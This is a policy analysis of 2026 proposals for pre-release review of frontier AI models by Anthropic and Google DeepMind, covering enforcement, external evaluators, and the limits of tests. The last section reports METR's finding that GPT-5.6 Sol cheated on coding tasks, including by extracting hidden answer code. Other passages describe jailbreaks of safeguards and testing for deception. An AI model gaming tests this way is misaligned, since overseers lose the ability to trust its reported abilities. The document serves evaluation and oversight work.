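The agency could then seek a fine for releasing a model with inadequately controlled risks. It could also seek to bar the developer from releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use.

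Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. Lawmakers could require it to go to court for every remedy, with a fast track or temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent. They could also limit it to acting on the four listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and a developer could challenge a decision through expedited judicial review.

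These limits would give the evaluator's opinion great weight. Suppose government scientists believe a model would help terrorists make a pathogen, but the developer and its evaluator both judge the risk to be low. If the ban on independent risk judgements applied, the agency could not act on its scientists' view. It would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked enough time or access. The agency could act at once if the evaluator agreed with the scientists.

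Another part of the framework would weaken this limit on government action. Anthropic would ideally like a government agency to become able to do the evaluations, possibly in place of private evaluators. The government's own finding of significant risk would then count as the independent evaluation that permits it to act. To keep the limit, lawmakers would have to separate the body that evaluates models from the body that enforces the law.

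Anthropic expects lawmakers to combine these options and suggests they could start with less strict measures. A law that relied only on fines could therefore fit the phrase "block or deter", but it would be far weaker than the headline about blocking dangerous models implied.

### Aircraft certification and the six-month cycle

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, cars and drugs, and names the US Federal Aviation Administration as an example to follow. He says frontier models should undergo technical testing and auditing, and the government should block or reverse the release of any that do not meet high safety standards. He also lists "pre-release testing of models" among the ideas with support across the political spectrum.

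Under Anthropic's framework, developers must publish risk reports on a regular schedule, and an evaluator reviews the most recent one. The framework has no equivalent of the FAA certification that a new aircraft design needs before airlines can carry passengers in it.

Suppose a developer publishes a risk report in January and its evaluator reviews it in February. In March, the developer releases a much more capable model. The developer has to publish a system card, but the framework does not require an evaluator to see the card or the model before release. The next risk report is due in July, and the review follows some weeks later. The public could use the model for four months or more before any required outside review was published.

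The proposed remedies would also come after release. A finding of significant risk counts as a violation when it concerns models "as deployed", and the usual ban would apply to the developer's further models. The framework allows restrictions on a model already in use, but only in extreme cases. The threat of a ban might well make developers careful, as the threat of losing a licence does in other industries, but it would not certify a model before release.

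Reviewing a whole company periodically has several advantages. A report every six months can cover models in internal use, as can the periodic assessments in OpenAI's blueprint. Several similar releases can share one analysis, and an evaluator without a launch deadline may find it easier to deliver bad news. These advantages don't help when the danger begins on the day of release, as it could with a model that finds software vulnerabilities for anyone who asks.

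Congress could turn the scheme into a true pre-release check with fairly small changes. The framework already defines which releases need a system card, so the law could require an independent evaluation for the same releases. The evaluator would need the draft card, the model with the safeguards the public would get, and a fixed minimum period to do its work. General release would wait until the evaluator had reported to the agency, which would need the power to hold back that particular model. An understaffed evaluator could then delay a release indefinitely, a problem OpenAI tried to solve with its deadline.

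By the end of November, Amodei was asking for controls at earlier stages. He had already pledged in September to let outsiders examine Anthropic's safety practices from the inside (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). On 30 November, he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He also wanted the law to block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the required risk assessments would cover models in internal use.

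One of the November ideas would create a fixed period for examining a model. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The wait would apply to using the model in AI research, so it would not by itself delay a public release. But it would give evaluators time with the model before it was used to help build its successor, which the June framework did not guarantee.

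### Anthropic's own rules on external review

Anthropic's own safety framework includes external review, but in a weaker form than the company asks Congress to impose. The table compares the proposed law with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The Long-Term Benefit Trust in the table is a governance body that Anthropic set up to hold the company to its mission.

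| | Proposed law | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer must arrange a review | Regularly, starting within six months of enactment | When a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or when the Trust requests it |
| Who selects the reviewer | The developer, though an agency could assign one | Anthropic, after consulting its board and with the Trust's approval |
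| What the reviewer receives | Unredacted risk report and system cards, the most capable models, answers to questions | Risk report with only legally necessary redactions, and some answers to questions |
| What the reviewer publishes | A review of the risk report, its redactions and any disagreements | The same, plus advice on reducing risk; a review that the Trust requests may stay private |
| Who acts on a bad result | Possibly an agency or a court | Anthropic's leadership |

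The trigger in Anthropic's policy is narrow. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Models cross that threshold if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI itself. A model could be very dangerous in biology or cybersecurity without meeting either test.

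Even then, review is required only if the redactions prevent a reader from judging whether the conclusions are right. Anthropic's chief executive, its board, the Trust or the officer responsible for the policy can decide that they do. The idea seems to be that outsiders can check a nearly complete report for themselves, but readers would have to take much of the evidence on trust even if nothing were redacted.

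The timing also limits what a reviewer can prevent, because the company may have already made its decision by the time the reviewer comments. Under the policy, the chief executive and the responsible officer approve the risk report and any plans that depend on it, then send the report to the board and the Trust. The external reviewer receives it within a week of that and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback earlier, and it hopes eventually to complete the full review before the board sees the report.

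Anthropic proposes stricter requirements in law than it has set for itself. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a reasonable argument against a unilateral promise to halt development, but a much weaker one for the narrow trigger for review, because a company can show its evidence to outsiders without slowing down very much. Anthropic also says that it treats such reviews as an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for them. Yet its proposed law would require every covered developer to start them within six months.

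GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* assessed the February rewrite, which introduced risk reports. It welcomed the added transparency but noted that the reports still relied largely on self-reporting. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi), Mowshowitz described flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle and thought the rewrite had broken promises that people had relied on. The proposed law would partly address both complaints, because an outsider would have to check the reports and a company could not rewrite the law.

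### The August report and the November threshold

METR reviewed the section on risks from automated research in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), with access to a private version and a large amount of other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

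METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months after the date its judgement applied to. The review gave the public an informed second opinion on an important claim, but it came too late to affect the release of a model that was ready in July.

The case also exposed a weakness in the confidentiality rules. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's review, though METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, about the redactions in METR's wider report on the pace of research at the company. He wrote that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions. He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder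 to check, but he thought publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but it left the company under review to decide how much of the evidence the public could see. Anthropic's framework does not specify who would settle a dispute over redactions under the proposed law.

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which the company based this finding on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic had already warned that it might be close in an earlier version of the filing, which Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească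 singură* dates to 2 November.

The announcement left unclear whether external review had become compulsory. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it is uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about the company's expected progress and the other is about a single model. But the review rule applies to a risk report that covers a model over the threshold, so Anthropic could have met the threshold as a company without having a model that triggers the rule. A law that required review at fixed intervals would avoid this ambiguity.

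### State laws

Anthropic would leave the states more power than OpenAI would. It opposes any preemption of state law unless Congress passes rules at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Even then, federal law would override state law only in specific areas, such as catastrophic-risk testing, the licensing of evaluators and closely related reporting.

States could still regulate everything else, including child safety and consumer protection, and courts would resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour. Complying with the federal rules would not automatically protect a developer from claims under state law. If there is no strong federal law, Anthropic wants the states to keep full authority to legislate.

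This position fits the company's support for the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. But because the framework lets lawmakers choose between strong and weak enforcement, people could disagree about whether a given federal law was strong enough to justify preemption. If "strongest measures" includes the power to block a model, OpenAI's blueprint would fall well short.

### Criticism of the proposal

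Some of the criticism concerns Anthropic's motives. The Next Web noted that the company published its framework while it was preparing to go public and fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply chain risk. Congress was also negotiating a deal that would trade preemption of state AI laws for online safety legislation. The Next Web interpreted the framework as an attempt to set the terms of the debate. That may be right, but the rules would apply to Anthropic too, and its motive is little evidence of whether they would work.

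The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* focuses on the politics of Amodei's essay and points out that he presents the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of AI-powered tyranny. The framework reflects the same worry about state power, which is why so much of its enforcement section concerns limits on the agency.

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, responded to the November essay by arguing that the limits on government were inadequate. His objections are also relevant to the June proposal. According to Freedom Bunker, he objected that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI and not at all about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. The June framework addresses this through the courts, the list of violations and the requirement to treat developers equally. It is harder to know whether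 those limits would hold against a determined government, and lawmakers might not adopt all of them.

Le Pogam also argued that rules designed for companies with many lawyers let the existing leaders write them and keep others out. Anthropic's thresholds, like OpenAI's, would exempt most small companies. His argument is stronger when applied to who sets the standards for evaluators and risk reports. Anthropic already publishes risk reports in roughly the form the law would require, so it would have less to change than a rival that does not.

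## What has Google DeepMind proposed, and where do other developers stand?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States set up a standards body to test frontier models before release. AI companies would pay most of its costs and the federal government would oversee it. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first. Later, a model would have to pass the body's tests before its developer could offer it in the US market. This requirement would take the final decision on release away from the developer, whereas OpenAI's blueprint leaves that decision with the developer. It would also apply before release, which Anthropic's June framework does not guarantee.

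Hassabis published the plan on 14 July in a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, while he was Google DeepMind's chief executive. In August he became its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role*. The essay is the closest thing to a Google DeepMind proposal, but in it Hassabis makes no promise on the company's behalf, even about submitting Google's own models for review.

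The plan followed the US government's improvised action against Anthropic in June. TechCentral reports that Amazon researchers had got around a safeguard on Claude Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, the researchers only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and in one case the model also wrote code to exploit them. Days after Fable 5 launched, the Commerce Department put it and Mythos 5 under export controls. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide, then negotiated for about two and a half weeks with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis told Axios the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

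### How the testing would work

The standards body would write the test procedures. In areas that affect national security, it would run the tests with federal agencies and the US National Labs, the government's large research laboratories. Some tests would measure what a model can do in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. Others would cover how a model behaves when it works on its own, such as whether it tries to get around its guardrails or shows signs of deception. The assessment would also cover the developer's practices, such as watermarking AI-generated images and keeping the model's written reasoning readable to humans.

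Hassabis wants the body to update the tests, perhaps every quarter at first, and to replace benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. It would begin by designing tests in consultation with the developers, so the companies under review would help design their own tests. Eventually it would write *held-out* tests, which developers cannot see in advance. A developer that knows the questions can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score is then a poor measure of how the model handles other questions. In tests for dangerous abilities, a developer could train the model to refuse the known questions while it still answered similar ones.

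Developers would share a model "up to 30 days before release". The essay's wording makes 30 days a maximum, although *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), an analysis for Fortune, gives the period as at least 30 days. A developer could satisfy that wording by sharing its model three days before launch, which would leave very little time for the tests Hassabis describes.

The 30-day window was not new either. National Law Review's *The Trump AI Executive Order* (2026) describes a similar offer in the June order, under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. That order dealt with cyber abilities, which the government would measure by a classified process. Hassabis would add biology and deception, and eventually make the tests compulsory. Lennett (2026) points out in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive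 Order* that the June order's text rules out using it to create a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement. Compulsory tests would therefore need some other legal basis, most likely an act of Congress.

Hassabis also doesn't say in the essay what would count as passing. A test of dangerous capability has no natural pass mark, because a model that is excellent at finding software flaws is useful to defenders as well as attackers. The body would have to judge whether the safeguards were strong enough for that level of ability, and Hassabis gives no standard or deadline for that judgement and no route of appeal. Release triggers the review, so a model that a company used only for its own research could escape it. Hassabis does expect self-improving systems to need robust safeguards, and he would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious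 enough.

### Which models would count

A model would qualify as "Frontier-class" by reaching certain scores on benchmarks that the body would choose and regularly update, and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish model cards (technical descriptions similar to system cards), vet key staff, keep their systems secure and put enough resources into safety research. Hassabis thinks developers would want the label because being tested would show that a company mattered.

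Benchmarks address one weakness of Anthropic's compute threshold, which can miss a capable model trained with relatively little compute, such as DeepSeek-V3. They could also exempt a weak model that took a lot of compute to train. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, complained in late 2026 about a draft bill that he said Anthropic's lobbyists were circulating. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports his claim that the bill's duties would start at a hundredth of the compute used for current frontier models. He also thought the bill would cover start-ups that only adapt someone else's open-weight model, because it would add the compute used for the original training to their own.

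Hassabis's scheme might not exempt those start-ups. The essay exempts non-frontier models and mentions start-ups and academia only as likely sources of such models, although TechCentral describes start-ups and academic systems as exempt. A small company that adapted a frontier-class open model would probably still have a frontier-class model.

The rising threshold creates a harder problem. Suppose the 2026 threshold covers a model that can find serious flaws in every major operating system. Two years later the best models are far more capable, and the body raises the threshold to match. A company could then release a model with the 2026 abilities without review, although those abilities would still be dangerous to any system whose flaws had not been fixed. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months today's cyber capabilities, along with much graver biological and nuclear threats, could exist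 in open-source models beyond any government's control. That forecast is a reason not to exempt every model behind the frontier. The body could fix this by adding a second, fixed threshold for dangerous abilities.

### Who would sit on the board

The essay specifies only that the board "includes independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives". Axios, after interviewing Hassabis, described a majority-independent board with winners of the Turing Award (computing's most prestigious prize) alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. TechCentral also reported that the plan included an independent majority. A Bloomberg report, republished as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), described a board of independent experts that would review the models, but didn't mention the other members.

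Hassabis seems to want an independent majority, but he did not write it into the proposal. A law could follow the essay's text and still give the companies most of the seats.

### The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority

Hassabis modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates brokerage firms in the United States. The firms fund it, mostly through fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, gives FINRA its authority and oversees it. Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to be members. FINRA can write rules for its members, inspect them, and fine, suspend or expel them. An expelled firm can no longer do most of its business.

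In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that FINRA's rules require its public governors to outnumber those from industry. They add that this has not ended concern about FINRA's independence, because members who represent the public can acquire conflicts of interest of their own.

Kahn cites several criticisms of FINRA's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over small investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA can label high-risk firms as "restricted", but SLCG Economic Consulting found that it labelled none in the first year, when at least 13 seemed to deserve it. SLCG works for firms involved in securities litigation,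 so it is not neutral, but it based its count on public records.

An AI standards body would differ from FINRA in several ways that weaken the comparison. FINRA mostly judges conduct against written rules, such as whether a broker misled a customer. An AI body would have to predict what millions of people could do with a model, and Nguyen and colleagues stress that there is no settled science for making such predictions. FINRA also spreads its costs over about 3,000 firms. An AI body would have only about five frontier developers to fund it, so each would pay a large part of its budget, and a threat by one of them to withdraw would be much more serious.

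Secrecy would also be a new problem. Nguyen and colleagues observe that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. A body with early access to every leading model would quickly produce such information and become a prime target for spies. FINRA also has legal power over its members, whereas a developer could leave Hassabis's scheme at any time during the voluntary stage.

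### Can the industry pay for its own watchdog?

The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding to the credit-rating system before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid for their ratings. Graham Steele reaches a similar view from financial history in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026). He accepts that self-regulatory bodies could have a narrow role, but not that they could replace public oversight.

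Hassabis has a practical reason for using the companies' money. Large-scale testing needs expensive computers and people who could earn far more at an AI company, and Congress may not pay for either. The companies could afford both, but taking their money doesn't require giving them influence over how the body spends it.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest a way to keep the two separate. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the work of defining "safe" and "tested". The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Research and public-interest organisations would carry out the evaluations, for example RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights. Companies would sign multi-year agreements tying their funding to model access, including access to internal models, so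 that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

This design addresses the funding objection better than the essay does, but it would take longer to build, and someone outside the industry would have to pay for the standards. A government that would not fund testing might not fund the standards either.

### From voluntary to compulsory

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads the safety research organisation LawZero, understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary review. His condition, quoted by Kahn, was "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards. Hassabis's essay contains no such roadmap. Testing would become compulsory once the procedure proves "effective and robust", but Hassabis does not say who would decide that or by when. A company that preferred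 voluntary review could therefore try to prolong it by continuing to find faults in the tests.

Tom Wheeler, a Brookings fellow and former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that the international bodies that set standards for banking and for preventing money laundering succeeded because ignoring their rules had serious consequences. TechCentral quotes his warning that when compliance is voluntary, "the outcome is only a suggestion".

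In Hassabis's favour, a compulsory test that does not work could block a safe model or give official approval to a dangerous one. A voluntary period would let the body find out which tests predict real trouble before anyone's business depended on the results. Nguyen and colleagues also want the body to state that its early findings are provisional, and to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's scores on one day. A law could allow a trial period but still set a date for compulsory testing and require a public explanation for any extension. That would meet most of Bengio's objection.

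Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the three company leaders' plans by the regulator each had in mind: an aviation regulator for Amodei, FINRA for Hassabis and the International Atomic Energy Agency for Altman. It said Amodei's agency could block a release from the first day, but Anthropic's published framework is less firm, since it offers lawmakers a choice of powers. Hassabis is vague about timing but clearer about the final rule, under which a frontier model that had not passed review could not enter the US market.

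A standards body might not restrain the government that oversees it. TechCentral notes that the plan would leave Washington's export-control powers in place, so officials could still act against a model outside the agreed process, as they did in June. A published procedure might make it harder to justify acting against a model that had just passed, but only a change in the law could prevent it.

### Foreign and open-weight models

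Hassabis wants the rules to apply to frontier-class models from any country, whether open or closed. TechCentral objects that he does not explain how a US body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

Access to the American market is the best available means of getting foreign companies to take the tests. Kahn points out that a foreign company that wanted US customers would have to pass the same tests as everyone else. He compares this to drug safety, where regulators in many countries rely heavily on US Food and Drug Administration decisions. If the tests were strict enough, other governments might use the results in the same way.

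This works for companies that sell access to a model, but much less well for those that publish the weights. No authority can recall a model once people have copied it. The US government could require American cloud companies to host only models that had passed review, which would discourage most businesses from using the others, but it could not stop someone from downloading the weights abroad and running them privately. Kahn notes that market access also gives no leverage over a model that a government builds for its own military.

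Other countries might also reject the body's authority. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American organisation as a judge of international standards, and they would reserve seats for allied governments from the start. TechCentral makes the same complaint for African countries, which use frontier models but would have no say in which ones reached them.

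### Does the body exist?

As of early December 2026, the standards body did not appear to exist. Hassabis had told Axios in July that he wanted it working "before year-end", which seemed possible for a few weeks. Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. Claims Journal's version of the report adds that Trump had not yet seen it, and that the tests, the funding and the SEC's exact role were unclear.

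Officials drafted an executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By 28 August, Hess (2026) had also described progress as stalled in *US still pinning down AI approach*. In September, Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, had spoken to Trump about their concerns with a plan for an industry-funded regulator and had stalled it. The article relies on unnamed sources and does not specify how closely that plan followed Hassabis's.

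On 29 September the White House took a lighter approach, a voluntary accord under which companies would police themselves. An Axios column from early December, republished by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026), reported "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks since Amodei's September call to slow down.

By then Hassabis was supporting broader, less specific initiatives. He endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on keeping humans in control of AI. On 4 December he backed principles launched by King Charles. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles are not intended to shape future regulation.

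### Where other developers stand

Microsoft has given the clearest support. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the essay "an important piece" and hoped to avoid "any one model drop that breaks the world". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI and co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, also endorsed the plan. He told Axios around the start of December that there was no way forward without regulation. Portfolio reports that he wanted the large auditing firms established in finance and aviation to do more of the checking, because no regulator yet had the technical skill.

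Suleyman, a competitor, also thought Google DeepMind had not gone as far as Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on independent audits and slowing down. Hassabis's essay does call for third-party auditors and allow for a coordinated slowdown. But by the time Suleyman made this comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, which goes well beyond anything Hassabis offered in July.

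xAI's position is hard to pin down. Musk called Hassabis's plan "a thoughtful framework overall and certainly a good starting point for discussions", and in September he supported Amodei's call to slow down. Yet Lennett reports that Musk was among those who pressed Trump to drop an earlier draft of the June executive order, and Hindustan Times names him among those who stalled the industry-funded regulator. He may have liked the general idea and disliked the administration's version. If the reports are right, his public praise is a poor guide to what he would accept in law.

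The evidence on Meta's position is mostly second-hand. The same two reports name Zuckerberg as an opponent of the May draft and of the industry-funded regulator. Axios heard in July that he was writing a memo on regulation, but no statement by him on pre-release review was found. Nvidia makes the chips that most developers use and also releases models. Huang publicly praised Trump's remark that the only AI regulation the country needs is a "strong and smart president". Hess reports that Nvidia also objected when the White House considered banning Chinese open models. No statement by Huang on testing models before release was found.

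Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the September accord, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists audits and third-party evaluations among the accord's commitments. So all three companies accept some outside review in principle, at least while it remains voluntary.

Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, takes nearly the opposite position to Hassabis. He argues that security comes from broad access to AI rather than from technological barriers, and he released his company's latest model openly. His argument has some force for defence, since many more people can study an open model and use it to find and repair flaws. But it does not address models that make biological attacks easier, where wide access helps the attacker and there may be no quick repair.

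Zhipu and the French developer Mistral signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but those do not require outside testing. Axios, Fortune and TechCentral quoted nobody from Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba in their reports on Hassabis's plan. These companies' views matter a great deal to the plan, because Moonshot's Kimi K3, released three days after the essay, already rivalled more expensive American models.

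## What can a reviewer examine before release, and how much can the tests show?

A reviewer can examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, how it tends to behave, whether the developer's argument about risk is sound, and whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. Each of these needs different access, and the interface ordinary customers use is enough for only a small part of the work.

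| Object of review | Access the reviewer needs | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | A version that does not refuse, a large computing budget, ideally several checkpoints | This version failed at these tasks with this much effort |
| Safeguards | The complete system the public will get, and details of how its protections work | Skilled attackers needed at least this long to get through |
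| The model's tendencies | Its written reasoning, realistic test settings, records of past incidents | The model rarely misbehaved in these situations |
| The developer's risk argument | Unredacted reports, internal test results, answers from staff | The conclusion follows from the evidence the reviewer saw |
| Compliance with the safety framework | Records of tests and decisions, interviews with staff | The developer did what its framework requires |

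### What the access is for

A reviewer who tests for dangerous capabilities needs a version of the model that does not refuse. If the public version refuses to plan a cyberattack, the reviewer learns that the refusal worked but not whether the model is capable of planning the attack. The reviewer needs to know this because users find ways around refusals, and someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away.

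Testing safeguards requires the opposite kind of access, to the whole system with every filter in place. Reviewers usually measure how long skilled attackers take to get through. In December 2025 the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised two years of such work. UK AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time its testers needed to find a *universal jailbreak*, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. That would deter most casual users, though a well-organised group could spend far longer. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours testers needed may overstate how hard the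 safeguards are to get past.

A reviewer needs to see a model's chain of thought to study its tendencies, because the same false statement can be a mistake or a deliberate deception. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour, had access to the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra but not of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It therefore had to compare Astra's reasoning with that of the older GPT-5.5, and could not tell how much had changed since Sol.

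A review of the developer's risk argument depends on documents and people. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report this way, and when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's risk claims.

Compliance reviews depend least on the model. If a safety framework requires a test for biological weapons knowledge before staff start using a new model, the reviewer would check when the test took place, when staff got access and who approved it. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined such reviews in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They expected reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also expected security risks, extra costs and some damage to companies' reputations, but thought practices from other industries could partly reduce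 these problems. They described minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of a review, so a company could start with the minimalist one.

### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** is the best practice they found in the industry at the start of 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one system.
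- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risk across the company.
- **AAL-3** would leave still fewer assumptions unchecked. Nobody can yet do an audit at this level.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. This is also not yet feasible.

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Most outside assessments fell well short of even AAL-1. Developers that gave deeper access could strongly influence when the assessment took place, what it covered and what the assessor published.

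Giving reviewers more access to the model would not be enough to close this gap. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. A well-tested model can still be dangerous if the company stores its weights carelessly or gives the model too much freedom in the company's own research. Most of the tests described below dealt with one model, and they seem to reach AAL-1 at best on this scale.

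### Claude Mythos Preview and the simulated network

UK AISI tests hacking ability partly on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, represents a corporate network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and UK AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

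The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but that the test could not establish whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI published its results later. The institute did not say how long it had access or whether Anthropic had withheld anything, and it reported no effect on the release.

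Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often the model succeeds. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of 6.7% to 65.2% for the success rate. At a true rate of 6.7%, three or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time. At 65.2%, three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

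Small differences between models therefore mean little on this range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and UK AISI later put the figure at 3. Neither result shows whether GPT-5.5 is better or worse than Mythos Preview.

In UK AISI's tests, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, double the earlier checkpoint's rate. If the two were equally capable, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance in about 37% of such comparisons. But in 3 of 10 attempts the newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had never completed, and this makes a real improvement more likely. UK AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change the estimate of the model's capabilities. A review of an early checkpoint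 may therefore understate the risk of the released model.

The uncertainty matters less if an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 30%, ten independent tries would give a 97% chance of at least one success. Even at the lower limit of 6.7%, the chance would be about 50%.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can finish on its own half the time. To estimate this for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave it more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

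The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reported on 26 June that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

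| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

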